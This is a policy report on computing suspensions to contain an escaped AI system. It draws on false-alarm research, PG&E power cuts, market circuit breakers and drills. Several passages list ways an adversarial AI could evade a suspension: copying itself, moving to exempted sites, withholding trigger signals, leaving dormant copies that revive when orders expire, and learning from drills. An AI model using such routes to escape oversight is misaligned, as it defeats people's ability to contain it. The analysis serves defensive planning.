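| Participants | 804 people, by telephone | 4,162 people, in four online surveys |
| Place and time | Counties with 17 recent weather events, 2008 to 2010 | Twelve southeastern states, summer 2016 |
| Behaviour measured | Response to an event in the past few weeks | Response to an earlier tornado alert |
| False alarms as people perceived them | 65% chose 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency | Average of 39 on a scale from 0 to 100 |
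| Actual false-alarm ratio | Above 50% in most areas | About 87% on average |
| Actual ratio and protective action | Less action where the ratio was higher | No significant relationship |
| Perceived frequency and protective action | No significant relationship | Slightly more action among people who perceived more false alarms |

The effect in the earlier survey is large enough to matter. By its estimates, raising the false-alarm ratio by ten percentage points reduces the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%. If 60% of people would otherwise have acted, about 55% would.

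In both surveys, people thought false alarms were much rarer than they are. One reason is that residents and forecasters count differently. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the stated time. A resident who sees a violent storm, or hears that a tornado hit the next town, may think the warning was right. Trainor and colleagues also point out that the service has no procedure for telling the public that a warning was false, or why.

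The gap between perceived and actual false alarm rates may be smaller than it looks. Lim and colleagues asked people how often false alarms occurred, on a numerical scale from "never" to "certainly", and compared the answers with the percentage of warnings that had been false. Someone who chose 39 may not have meant that 39% of warnings were false.

It is harder to explain how false alarms could change people's behaviour if people don't notice how common false alarms are. People might learn from experience without keeping count, as drivers learn which junctions are usually clear. The result could also come from other differences between places. The 804 people in the telephone survey came from the areas of only 17 events, so a few unusual counties could have produced the pattern. Also, only 11% of the households approached took part.

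The later survey might have missed a real effect. Its counties averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years, so one extra tornado could change a county's ratio by about eight percentage points. A measure that depends so much on chance tends to hide any relationship with behaviour. Participants also had to remember what they had done, whereas the telephone interviewers called within weeks.

People who follow the weather closely probably notice more false alarms and are also more likely to take shelter, which may explain the odd finding that people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to act. In the same surveys, 58% of participants said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it. Participants generally felt relieved and grateful when no tornado came, and were no angrier than during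 the warning. These responses are encouraging, but people are poor judges of how they will behave after repeated false alarms.

The tornado research makes it plausible that repeated false alarms modestly reduce compliance, but gives little support to the fear that people stop responding altogether. However, sheltering from a tornado usually takes less than an hour, and a compute suspension would be much more disruptive.

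### When obeying is expensive

Hurricane evacuations are a better comparison, since people have to leave home and may lose several days' pay. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered nearly identical coastal evacuations for hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) presents interviews that Dow and Susan Cutter conducted within two weeks of Fran, including 271 in two South Carolina towns.

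Evacuation rose after the first false alarm, from 42% for Hurricane Bertha to 60% for Hurricane Fran, and 76% of people made the same choice both times. Fran was the stronger storm, so evacuation might have risen even more if Bertha had not been a false alarm. But few people mentioned false alarms when they explained their choices. Of the 21% who said they would stay for another hurricane, most had stayed for both of these, usually because they thought their homes were safe.

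Officials did lose credibility. Residents relied more on the Weather Channel and made up their own minds. Fewer than 2% of those who said their next decision would depend on circumstances mentioned an official order. People could lose faith in the governor and still evacuate, because they could see the storm's path on television. In an AI emergency there may be no equivalent of the Weather Channel, and people who distrusted officials would then have little other information to act on.

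Practical difficulties also discouraged people from leaving. Hilton Head, one of the towns, has a single road to the mainland, and confusion during the Bertha evacuation caused a large traffic jam. Some residents delayed leaving until it became clear that they didn't need to go. About 7% of people stayed because of work.

England's Covid app shows even more clearly how people can believe a warning and still avoid it. The app told users to isolate for up to ten days if their phone had been near the phone of someone who later tested positive. In mid-July 2021, it sent more than 600,000 alerts a week in England and Wales. Shops and factories ran short of staff, and newspapers called it the "pingdemic".

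Most of these alerts were false alarms in that the contact was real but the person was not infected. Research on the app's first months in 2020 found that about 6% of the people it notified later developed symptoms and tested positive. If that share still held, roughly 16 in 17 of those who stayed at home were not infected, a slightly worse record than that of the detector in the running example. The isolation could still have been worthwhile, because nobody knew which of the 17 was infected.

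Opinion polls that month found that a noticeable minority of users had deleted the app or switched off its contact tracing. Even users who trusted the technology had reason to do this, since ten days at home could cost them their wages and the app's alerts, unlike calls from the official contact tracers, carried no legal duty to isolate. We can't tell from the polls whether users doubted the alerts or feared losing pay, and the end of other restrictions around the same time may also have influenced them. Users who deleted the app also stopped receiving warnings, so a count of how many people obeyed the alerts they received would have missed them.

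Anxiety can have a similar effect. In Carnation, Washington State, a siren meant to warn of a dam failure has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that she would still panic if she heard it, but would wait to find out whether it was real. In WKMG's *Hurricane fatigue* (2026), mental health experts say repeated storm threats create a cycle of stress and exhaustion that leads some Floridians to ignore evacuation orders. This is expert opinion, and some of the storm warnings may have been accurate. A suspension that stopped a real AI threat could likewise leave people less willing to accept another suspension.

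### Officials who wait for more evidence

American tornado forecasters have deliberately become more cautious about issuing warnings. Since about 2012 they have reduced the share of warnings that prove false, but they also detect a smaller share of tornadoes and give less notice, according to research that Lim and colleagues cite. Simmons argues in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that reducing false alarms still has merit. His research with Sutter found that false alarms and the length of notice affect casualties by about the same amount. The forecasters may therefore have made a reasonable trade, if people respond better to the warnings that remain.

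England's officials also changed their app under pressure. From 2 August 2021, when an infected person had no symptoms, the app looked for contacts from the previous two days instead of five, so it sent fewer alerts. Infections had already been falling for about two weeks by then, so it is hard to tell how much the change helped.

The World Health Organization's response to a new H1N1 influenza in 2009 is a more disputed case. It declared an international emergency in April and a pandemic in June. Governments bought large amounts of vaccine, much of which they never used, and the disease was milder than many had feared. In 2010 a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the organisation of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. Others suspected that drug companies had influenced its advisers. A review chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had also reviewed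 the American swine flu programme of 1976, found no evidence of wrongdoing. Researchers later estimated that the virus killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, so it was hardly a false alarm.

Five years later, critics accused the World Health Organization of acting too late on Ebola. The outbreak in Guinea became public in March 2014, and Médecins Sans Frontières soon warned that its spread was unprecedented. The WHO declared an international emergency only on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000, and an independent panel criticised the delay.

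In May 2014 the World Health Organization declared an emergency over the spread of polio, which suggests that the criticism over influenza had not made officials reluctant to declare emergencies in general. This weakens the case that the criticism made them hesitate over Ebola. The polio declaration was probably easier, though, because few people could doubt that the threat was real.

The officials' own reasons don't settle the matter either. In internal emails from June 2014, obtained by the Associated Press, they worried that declaring an emergency over Ebola might anger the affected countries, damage their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. The row over influenza may have made these consequences seem more important, but they had reason to worry about them anyway.

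There are other good explanations for the delay. The organisation had cut its budget for outbreaks and crises by about half, and information from the affected countries was poor. No previous Ebola outbreak had exceeded 500 known cases, so officials had reason to expect that this one would end the same way. The organisation's later decisions don't show a simple reaction to criticism either. It declared an emergency over birth defects linked to the Zika virus in February 2016, but its advisers rejected a declaration over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo three times before supporting one in July 2019. The criticism of 2009 may have contributed to the delay in 2014, but there is no good evidence that it was the main cause.

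### Adding the damage to the threshold

The cost-loss rule can include harm to later compliance. Suppose a false alarm lowers containment effectiveness from 0.50 to 0.45, and there is a 5% chance of a real threat before compliance recovers. The expected cost, *D*, is

*D* = 0.05 × (0.50 − 0.45) × $3 trillion = $7.5 billion.

This cost arises only if the alarm is false. Suspending is therefore worthwhile when

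*p* > (*C* + *D*)/(*eL* + *D*),

which raises the action threshold from 2% to about 2.5%. An alarm with an 8.3% chance of being real would still justify a suspension easily.

The result depends heavily on how long compliance takes to recover. With weekly checks and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a 5% chance of a real threat arising before compliance recovers corresponds to a recovery time of about a year. If recovery took five years, the chance would be about 23%, the expected cost $34 billion and the threshold 4.2%. There is no good estimate of the recovery time for anything like a compute suspension. Experiments on weather forecasts suggest that people can remain distrustful even after the forecasts improve.

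Repeated losses could eventually change the decision. If each false alarm permanently removed a tenth of the remaining effectiveness, then after about thirteen false alarms, an alarm with an 8.3% chance of being real would no longer justify a suspension. At the detector's false alarm rate, this would take about 25 years. A government with a less accurate detector could reach that point much sooner.

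Officials' reluctance to suspend computing again could do more damage than weaker compliance. Suppose a false alarm embarrasses them so much that they demand a 10% probability of a real threat before the next suspension. They would then ignore the detector's alarms at 8.3%, although acting on each one would save $94 billion on average. With weekly checks, ignoring them would cost an average of $53 billion a year, about seven times the $7.5 billion lost to weaker compliance. The figures are invented, but they show why officials should estimate how much compliance they would lose before citing the cry-wolf effect as a reason to wait.

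### From the public to a few dozen operators

The research on storms concerns large numbers of people who mostly decide for themselves whether to comply. A suspension order would go to perhaps forty data-centre operators with lawyers, engineers and a legal duty to obey. Nobody appears to have studied how such companies respond to repeated false alarms, so any comparison has to account for these differences.

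Tornado warnings may work partly because people underestimate how many are false. Operators wouldn't make that mistake, because they would know the date, length and cost of every suspension and would probably share that information with each other. Disbelief might matter less for them, since a company can obey an order it thinks is foolish. But cost would matter more, because a family that takes shelter loses only an hour, while an operator might lose millions of dollars and some of its customers.

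With so few companies, one refusal can also do far more damage than one householder ignoring a tornado warning, which leaves the other households just as safe. Suppose the suspect system is in four of forty similar data centres, nobody knows which, and a copy left running in any of them would undo the benefit of the suspension. If one operator refuses to stop, there is a 10% chance that its site is one of the four, so the average effectiveness falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the same drop as in the calculation above. If four operators refuse, it falls to about 0.32, and the threshold rises to 3.1%.

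An operator can weaken a suspension without openly refusing, for example by asking for the order in writing, checking the official's authority and waiting for its board to meet. If effectiveness falls by half a percentage point an hour, as in an earlier example, a ten-hour delay also lowers it from 0.50 to 0.45. Some of those checks would be sensible, because a criminal could send a fake order. The government could make them quicker by agreeing with operators in advance on secure contacts and a standard form for orders.

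After several false alarms, operators might go to court sooner. A judge who had seen four needless suspensions could reasonably ask for stronger evidence before allowing a fifth. A rule like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, which would keep an order in force during a challenge, would prevent much of the immediate delay. But a company might still prefer to resist and pay a fine.

Operators could also build their next data centres in countries that suspend computing less often, and their customers can transfer some work abroad within hours. This would be hard to notice at first, because every operator still in the country might obey orders while a growing share of the machines lay beyond the government's reach. A government that measured only obedience would miss the loss, just as a count of people obeying the Covid app would leave out those who had deleted it.

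Anthropic's quick compliance in June 2026 is weak evidence of how operators would respond to repeated orders, because the company was responding to a first order and could keep its other models running. A company facing its fifth order to switch off everything might act differently.

Repeated suspensions might have one benefit, because the first could reveal outdated telephone numbers, backup systems that don't start and machines that nobody knows how to stop safely. If fixing these problems made the next suspension ten hours faster, the five-point gain in effectiveness could offset the loss from lower trust. However, operators would learn much of this from a drill, at a small fraction of the cost.

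### Explaining the alarm afterwards

Officials can also try to limit the damage by explaining why a false alarm occurred. Mackie (2023) writes in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, that people who understand the cause of a single false alarm are usually no less likely to respond to the next warning. Information afterwards can also make people more willing to accept repeated false alarms, although they tend to act less over time on hazards that produce many of them.

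This advice is plausible, but the note summarises research and doesn't report a trial of different explanations. Trainor and colleagues provide some indirect support. When they asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen, and 35% described a warning without good cause. Some of the second group spoke of lies. People care whether a mistake was reasonable, but how they defined a false alarm did not significantly predict whether they took protective action.

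Explaining the decision rule in advance seems to achieve little. In another version of the road-salting task, some of the 164 participants saw the arithmetic behind the advice and others read about its long-term benefits. Neither group trusted the advice significantly more or made better decisions on average than people who received it without an explanation. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* also found little evidence that explaining how probabilities lead to a recommendation can replace giving the probabilities.

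Officials would therefore do better to announce the probability when they order a suspension. If they say there is an 8% chance that an AI system is loose, finding nothing doesn't contradict them. The prefect of Guadeloupe didn't have this defence, because he had put the chance of nothing happening at 1 in 10,000.

A good record would take a long time to build. Even if every 8.3% estimate were right, there would be a 42% chance that none of the first ten suspensions responded to a real threat. The public might reasonably wonder whether officials were exaggerating, and officials would have no statistics to prove they weren't. They would need to show that each decision was sound on the evidence available at the time.

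The operators will want more detail than the public. An engineer may accept a false alarm after seeing the strange network traffic that caused it and the fault behind that traffic. But publishing the same information could teach an attacker, or an AI system, how to avoid the detector. Officials could give operators a confidential technical report and publish a shorter account with the original probability, the reason for the mistake and the changes they have made.

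They should also correct an error quickly. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones a warning of an approaching missile and took 38 minutes to send them a correction. Research that Mackie cites found that people looked for more information and watched what others did, and that some became fatalistic or had lingering symptoms of traumatic stress. An operator that had already stopped its machines would want to know at once that it could restart them.

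Sometimes officials won't know whether an alarm was false. Investigators may search the stopped machines and find nothing, either because no system was there or because it had hidden or left. In the earlier example, officials would end the suspension with a 1.1% chance that the threat was real. If they called this a false alarm and the system reappeared a month later, people would have good reason to distrust both the suspension and the explanation.

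## Partial, staged and time-limited suspensions

A false alarm does less damage if the suspension it triggers is small or short. Officials could shut down four data centres instead of forty, slow the machines instead of stopping them, or order a suspension that ends after three days unless someone renews it. Because each option causes less disruption, it can be worth using at a lower probability that the threat is real. But a smaller suspension may also prevent less of the harm, and it may warn an AI system that a bigger one is coming.

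### Four data centres today or forty tomorrow

In the running example, stopping forty similar data centres costs $30 billion and prevents half of a $3 trillion loss. Suppose investigators think there is a 40% chance that the suspect system is confined to four of them. Stopping only those four costs $3 billion and prevents 20% of the loss on average (0.4 × 0.5). The threshold for stopping the four is 3/(0.2 × 3,000), or 0.5%, compared with 2% for stopping all forty.

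The narrow option also makes the broad one harder to justify. Stopping the other 36 sites would cost another $27 billion and prevent another 30% of the loss, or $900 billion. If officials can act only once, they should stop only the four sites when the probability is between 0.5% and 3%, and all forty when it is above 3%.

Decision-makers can usually act more than once. Suppose a test will show by tomorrow whether the threat is real and where the system is running, but waiting for the result reduces the effectiveness of a broad stop from 50% to 38%.

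| Plan | Average cost if the threat is 3% likely | Average cost if it is 8.3% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $90 billion | $249 billion |
| Stop all forty today | $75 billion | $155 billion |
| Wait, then stop all forty tomorrow if the threat is real | $57 billion | $157 billion |
| Stop four today and the rest tomorrow if the system is there | $55 billion | $147 billion |
| The same, but the first stop alerts the system | $65 billion | $174 billion |

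Stopping four sites first is the cheapest plan at both probabilities if the system doesn't react. The last row assumes that a system running elsewhere notices the first stop and spreads faster, so the next day's broad stop prevents only 20% of the loss. Officials would then do better to stop everything at once if the probability is 8.3%, or to leave all forty sites running and investigate quietly if it is 3%.

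The plan also depends on the 40% chance that the four sites contain the whole system. If the chance were only 10%, stopping them first would be slightly worse than stopping all forty at 8.3%. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident too big for one data centre would probably involve many copies or many cooperating agents, so stopping two or three sites would rarely be enough. But he also describes a short period after an escape when a capable system still depends on machines that people can identify. A narrow stop is most useful then, though officials may not know whether that period is over.

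### Slowing a system before stopping it

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, lists several measures milder than a shutdown. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to consider making companies able to slow a model's output, limit its users or its computing, disable particular capabilities, suspend the model, shut it down, and move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

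Slowing a system gives investigators more time. In the earlier example, officials who put the probability of a threat at 8.3% could wait about 22 hours for a conclusive test. If slowing the system cut its rate of spread by 80%, they could wait about 110 hours. A hospital using the same model would get slower answers, but this is usually better than losing access to the model.

But a system can copy itself to another server with a few commands and a large file transfer, so limiting the model's output might barely delay the copying. The company would have to restrict outgoing network traffic as well. The company also can't slow copies already running on someone else's machines.

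The steps that follow the first measure should depend on the kind of threat. Gruetzemacher's automatic circuit breakers are for accidents, and operators expect to reset them soon. Against an adversary, he recommends deliberate escalation, in which increasingly senior people approve each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the system is contained. If officials mistake an adversary for an accident, they will reset the breakers too early. The opposite mistake could keep a hospital offline for weeks because of a software fault.

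When officials are unsure about the threat, it seems sensible to trip the breaker quickly but wait before resetting it. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting machines in a "safe mode" while engineers run checks, and designing breakers so that a damaged one leaves the machines disconnected. He thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for shutting down power or industrial production, because a false alarm would do too much harm.

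### California's power cuts

California's electricity companies probably have the most experience of switching off shared infrastructure because of a forecast. Strong winds can bring down power lines or blow branches onto them, and the sparks have started some of the state's worst fires. Switching off a line removes that source of fire, much as stopping a data centre would stop a system running inside it. But an AI system might find a way to keep running elsewhere, and there are no decades of records for checking predictions about AI threats, as there are for wind forecasts.

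On 4 October 2019, meteorologists at the electricity company PG&E saw signs that strong, dry winds would arrive the following week. The closest match in their records was the weather of 8 and 9 October 2017, when several catastrophic fires broke out in the company's territory. According to PG&E's (2019) report to its regulator, government forecasters agreed about the danger. A designated officer approved the first power cuts on 8 October, and the company shut off the first line at 12:09 a.m. the next day.

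About 729,000 customers in 35 counties lost power. More people than that were affected, since one customer can be a whole household. About 30,000 customers were in a programme for people with medical needs, including those who rely on electricity to move around or stay alive.

PG&E cut the power in four phases as the wind reached different areas. When the wind was late reaching the hills around San Francisco Bay, the officer in charge delayed one phase by five hours. Finer modelling then let the company shrink the last phase, in Kern County, and tell some customers they would keep their power after all. Switches that isolate sections of a line kept the power on for about 77,000 customers. The company also left most of its high-voltage transmission lines on, because inspections had rated them low risk.

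Power stayed off after the dangerous weather had passed because crews had to inspect every line before switching it back on. The last customers waited more than a day after the final all-clear. Crews found damage or hazards in 120 places, a count that PG&E's *Final Update for 10/9 PSPS Event* (2019) lowered to 116. The company presented these as evidence that it had averted fires. Some of those lines probably would have sparked, but nobody can tell how many fires would have followed, and PG&E had a reason to make the shutoff look necessary.

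Another cut, from 23 to 25 October, affected about 177,000 customers (PG&E, 2019), and PG&E began two more on 26 and 29 October. At the peak, nearly a million customers in 38 counties had no electricity, some for as long as a week (Los Angeles Times, *PG&E should be fined $166 million for botched power shut-offs*, 2020).

Nobody kept a reliable total of the cost. Bisnow's *Why NorCal's Shut-Off, Fire Cost Are So Hard To Quantify* describes state and federal agencies referring a reporter from one to another because it was unclear which of them was responsible for calculating it. Michael Wara of Stanford University produced the best-known figure, using a standard calculator for the cost of power failures. He estimated that the first October cut would cost households $65 million, and households and small businesses together $2.5 billion, according to News Sniffer's *California power outages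 could cost region more than $2bn, some experts say*. Divided among the customers PG&E later counted, that is about $100 a household and $30,000 a business.

If a power cut cost $2.5 billion and would fully prevent a loss of $13.5 billion, the amount PG&E agreed to pay fire victims that year, it would be worth making when the chance of that loss was above roughly 19%. Counting deaths from fires would lower that threshold, and counting harm to patients from the cuts would raise it.

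There is now some evidence that planned power cuts harm patients. *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization* (Wilner, Jones-Ngo and colleagues, 2026) examined emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions in California from 2013 to 2019. It compared the day each patient needed care with the same weekday in other weeks of that month, in the same postal area. During cuts that left more than 593 customers in an area without power, the odds of needing such care were 6% higher for respiratory illness and 29% higher for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition that leaves some patients dependent on oxygen machines. When there was also wildfire smoke, the increases were 16% and 37%.

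The study found no increase in heart or psychiatric emergencies, but it didn't include deaths outside hospital or identify which patients had lost power themselves. The number of customers cut off mattered more than the length of the cut, which might suggest making cuts smaller before making them shorter. But half the cuts lasted more than 86 hours, so the study can't show the effects of a two-hour cut. Batteries for oxygen machines often last three or four hours, long enough for a two-hour cut but not for an 86-hour one.

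The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) objected mainly to how PG&E carried out the cuts. In the first one, the company's website failed under the traffic and about 23,000 customers got no warning. Within days, the CPUC told PG&E to aim to restore power within 12 hours instead of 48, according to ABC7 News' *California Public Utilities Commission sanctions PG&E over power outages* (2019). The commission's consumer watchdog later recommended a fine of nearly $166 million. In May 2021, a CPUC judge imposed a penalty of $106 million for failures including inaccurate maps and no warning to about 50,000 customers in three cuts (CPUC, 2021).

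PG&E had to pay only $20 million more, because the judge deducted $86 million in bill credits that the company had already given customers at the governor's request. Each household had received $100 and each small business $250. Wara estimated that the credits roughly covered an average household's loss but less than 1% of an average business's. PG&E still wasn't liable for its customers' losses.

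Governments could judge the decision to suspend computing separately from how it is carried out. An official who orders a suspension for good reasons shouldn't be penalized if the threat proves false, but a cloud provider that fails to warn hospitals about the suspension should be.

PG&E's later power cuts were much smaller. The company cut off more than 2 million customers in 2019, 653,000 in 2020 and 80,400 in 2021, Courthouse News reports. The number of cuts fell only from seven to six and then five, so the average cut shrank from nearly 290,000 customers to about 16,000. Milder weather may explain part of this, but the company had also installed more switches and weather stations. PG&E says it restored power about 10 hours after the weather cleared in 2020, compared with 17 in 2019. Regulators still sought more than $22 million from three companies over the 2020 cuts, partly because the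 companies had not explained how they decided to cut power.

Since 2021 PG&E has also set many lines to switch off within a tenth of a second if something touches them. Like Gruetzemacher's circuit breaker, this setting responds to a fault instead of a forecast. The company says the setting has prevented many fires, but customers get no warning before the power goes off.

The forecast-based cuts have continued. PG&E made six in 2024 and lists four for 2025. They have also missed some of the worst fires. Wilner and colleagues point out that no cut preceded the Dixie Fire of 2021, which PG&E's lines caused, or the deadly Eaton Fire near Los Angeles in 2025, which another company's equipment is suspected of causing.

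### Exemptions and fallbacks

PG&E's decision to leave transmission lines on spared many customers an outage, but it also allowed one of that autumn's largest fires. On the evening of 23 October 2019, the company switched off local lines near Geyserville, in Sonoma County, but left a transmission line running because the forecast winds didn't meet its criteria for shutting off transmission lines. State investigators found that this line started the Kincade Fire, which burned about 78,000 acres and destroyed more than 370 buildings.

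An AI system could exploit an exemption. If officials exempt hospitals, an agent that already has hospital passwords can move its work there. In the running example, if the system were in one of the forty data centres and equally likely to be in any of them, leaving four on would lower effectiveness from 50% to 45%. If it had read the list of exemptions and moved to one of those four, the suspension might achieve nothing.

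Exempting too few systems from a suspension can be as dangerous as exempting too many. During the winter storm of February 2021, Texas utilities cut power to large areas to keep the grid from collapsing. Some of those areas contained gas wells and processing plants that nobody had registered as essential. Cutting their power reduced the supply of gas to power stations, which made the shortage worse. A suspension could fail in the same way if officials exempted a hospital but shut down the service its staff use to log in.

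Exempting specific tasks would be safer than exempting whole buildings. Patient records, for example, need storage and ordinary processors, not the specialised chips that run large AI models, so a provider could keep the records available on a separate group of machines and block most of those machines' outgoing connections. A small AI agent might still survive there, but it would have less computing power and fewer ways to leave. Providers would have to separate the machines well before an emergency. They would also have to keep the list of exempt tasks short, because nearly every customer would ask for an exemption.

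Other customers might fall back on an older AI model or on paper. When Anthropic disabled Fable and Mythos in June 2026, its other models stayed available, so many customers could switch to those. A fallback fails if the older model has the same weakness or uses passwords the suspect system has stolen. It can also fail because too many people switch to it at once. Some people suspected this had happened to ChatGPT during the outages of 3 September.

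### Triggers that everyone knows

Officials can save time by agreeing in advance what will trigger a stop, as stock exchanges do. In the United States, stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops again if the fall reaches 13%, and ends for the day at 20%.

The first trigger tripped four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed after 15 minutes each time. The index never reached the second trigger, although it closed almost 12% down on 16 March. A securities industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. Its members had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

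China introduced a similar rule on 4 January 2016, which paused trading for 15 minutes at 5% and ended it for the day at 7%. Share prices hit both limits that afternoon. On 7 January they hit both again in less than half an hour, falling the last two points within minutes of the restart. The regulator suspended the rule that night. It said the rule had done more harm than good, partly because of a "magnet effect", in which investors hurry to sell before a halt stops them from trading.

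In a 1994 theoretical model by the finance professor Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, traders who fear a trading halt sell earlier, which makes the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a more recent paper by Hui Chen and colleagues, also predicts larger price swings as a halt approaches.

Evidence from real markets is mixed. A study of Taiwan's stock exchange found that prices sped up clearly as they approached the upper daily limit, but only weakly as they approached the lower one. Research in Spain, where reaching a limit leads to a short auction, found no magnet effect. Traders may have less reason to hurry when they expect to trade again within minutes. In China, by contrast, the second trigger stopped trading until the next day, and it was only two percentage points below the first.

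A known trigger for suspending computing could prompt both customers and an AI system to act sooner. Companies that expected their cloud region to stop might copy their data and move their programs elsewhere, perhaps taking the suspect system with them. An adversarial system with access to a plan to suspend computing after three warning signs could avoid showing the third, or escape after the second. Pausing a market can calm traders, but a pause in computing might not have that effect on an AI system.

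Officials could publish who decides and what each step involves but keep the exact detection limits secret. This would make it harder for the public to check whether officials had followed their own rules, so a court or parliamentary committee should hold a sealed copy of the limits. Officials should also avoid China's mistake of putting a mild step and a drastic one so close together that the first makes people prepare for the second.

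### Orders that expire

A short suspension can cost much less per day than a long one, because firms can often make up a day or two of lost work. But if investigators can't find and remove the AI system in that time, a short suspension may only postpone the harm.

Automatic expiry forces officials to decide whether a suspension is still justified. In Britain, emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The AI Kill Switch Act has no similar limit on shutdown orders. In Guadeloupe in 1976, an expiry rule would have made officials justify keeping evacuees from their homes long after the evidence for an eruption had weakened.

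The right deadline depends on how well investigators can search. In the earlier example of searching the stopped machines, a three-day limit would suit the faster search, and a limit of about a week would suit the slower one. Whoever renews the order should have to state the current probability and what investigators found in the last few days.

Renewing a time-limited measure can easily become a habit. American national emergencies end after a year unless the president extends them, but for more than four decades presidents kept extending the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. A computing suspension would cause more daily complaints than most national emergencies, so officials would face more pressure to end it.

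An AI system could also wait for the suspension to end. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system's dormant copies could come with a small program that monitors the news and revives the system when governments relax their restrictions. A published end date would make this easier, but a secret one would leave hospitals and banks unable to plan, so it would be better for the order to expire in stages. Machines could restart in safe mode on the third day and regain full network access only after passing checks.

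### Why cutting the power may not stop the machines

In 2025 Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which some people called a kill switch for data centres. It covers large electricity users, generally those needing at least 75 megawatts. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility cut their supply in a grid emergency, when it would otherwise have to black out homes. The grid operator can also tell large users with enough backup generation to switch to it or reduce their demand.

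The law protects the grid, and a data centre that switches to its own diesel generators helps the grid just as much as one that stops. This is a serious weakness for containing an AI system, because the machines keep running. If a site has fuel for 48 hours and the suspension's effectiveness falls by half a percentage point an hour, cutting the grid supply first lowers effectiveness from 50% to 26% before any machine stops. That raises the threshold from 2% to about 3.8%, and the operator might prolong the delay by having more diesel delivered.

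Some new sites may not need the grid. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026) reports that Caterpillar is installing 4 gigawatts of gas generators for a data-centre campus in Utah, more than the power demand of Austin, Texas. A planned complex in Texas would run on four new nuclear reactors and three new gas plants. If such a site has no grid connection, a utility can't switch it off. A site that needs less than 75 megawatts could easily hold a copy of a dangerous model, but the Texas law would generally not apply to it.

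The law could still help a suspension. It makes large users disclose their backup generators, so officials would know which sites could keep running in a power cut and for how long, and it gives utilities a tested way to cut these users' power. To stop the machines, though, officials would need to give the data centre's operator an order that also covered the generators, and send inspectors to the site to check that the operator obeyed. An engineer at the site can stop the AI chips and leave the cooling and fire alarms on, which a power cut can't do.

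### Practising before an emergency

Netflix runs its video service on Amazon's cloud. For years it has deliberately switched off some of its own servers during working hours to make sure customers don't notice, and it later practised for the loss of a whole cloud region. When Amazon's Northern Virginia region had serious problems in September 2015, Netflix said these exercises had saved it from significant disruption. This is the company's own account, but it is better evidence of readiness than a written plan.

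Netflix coped by moving its customers to other regions, but a mass suspension might stop those regions too. A useful drill would therefore have to remove the usual alternatives. A hospital could spend an hour treating patients without its cloud records, with staff ready to restore them if anyone was in danger. A provider could shut down a small group of volunteers' machines to see how long the order took to reach the right engineer.

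An AI system with access to staff messages could learn from a drill which sites officials stop first. Participants who know the date may also prepare so well that the results are better than they would be in a real emergency.

Staff can mistake a surprise drill for a real emergency. The false missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018 began as an unannounced exercise. The recorded message included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "this is not a drill", and an employee who believed the threat was real sent the alert. Staff practising a suspension should send test orders through a separate system that can't stop any machine outside the drill.
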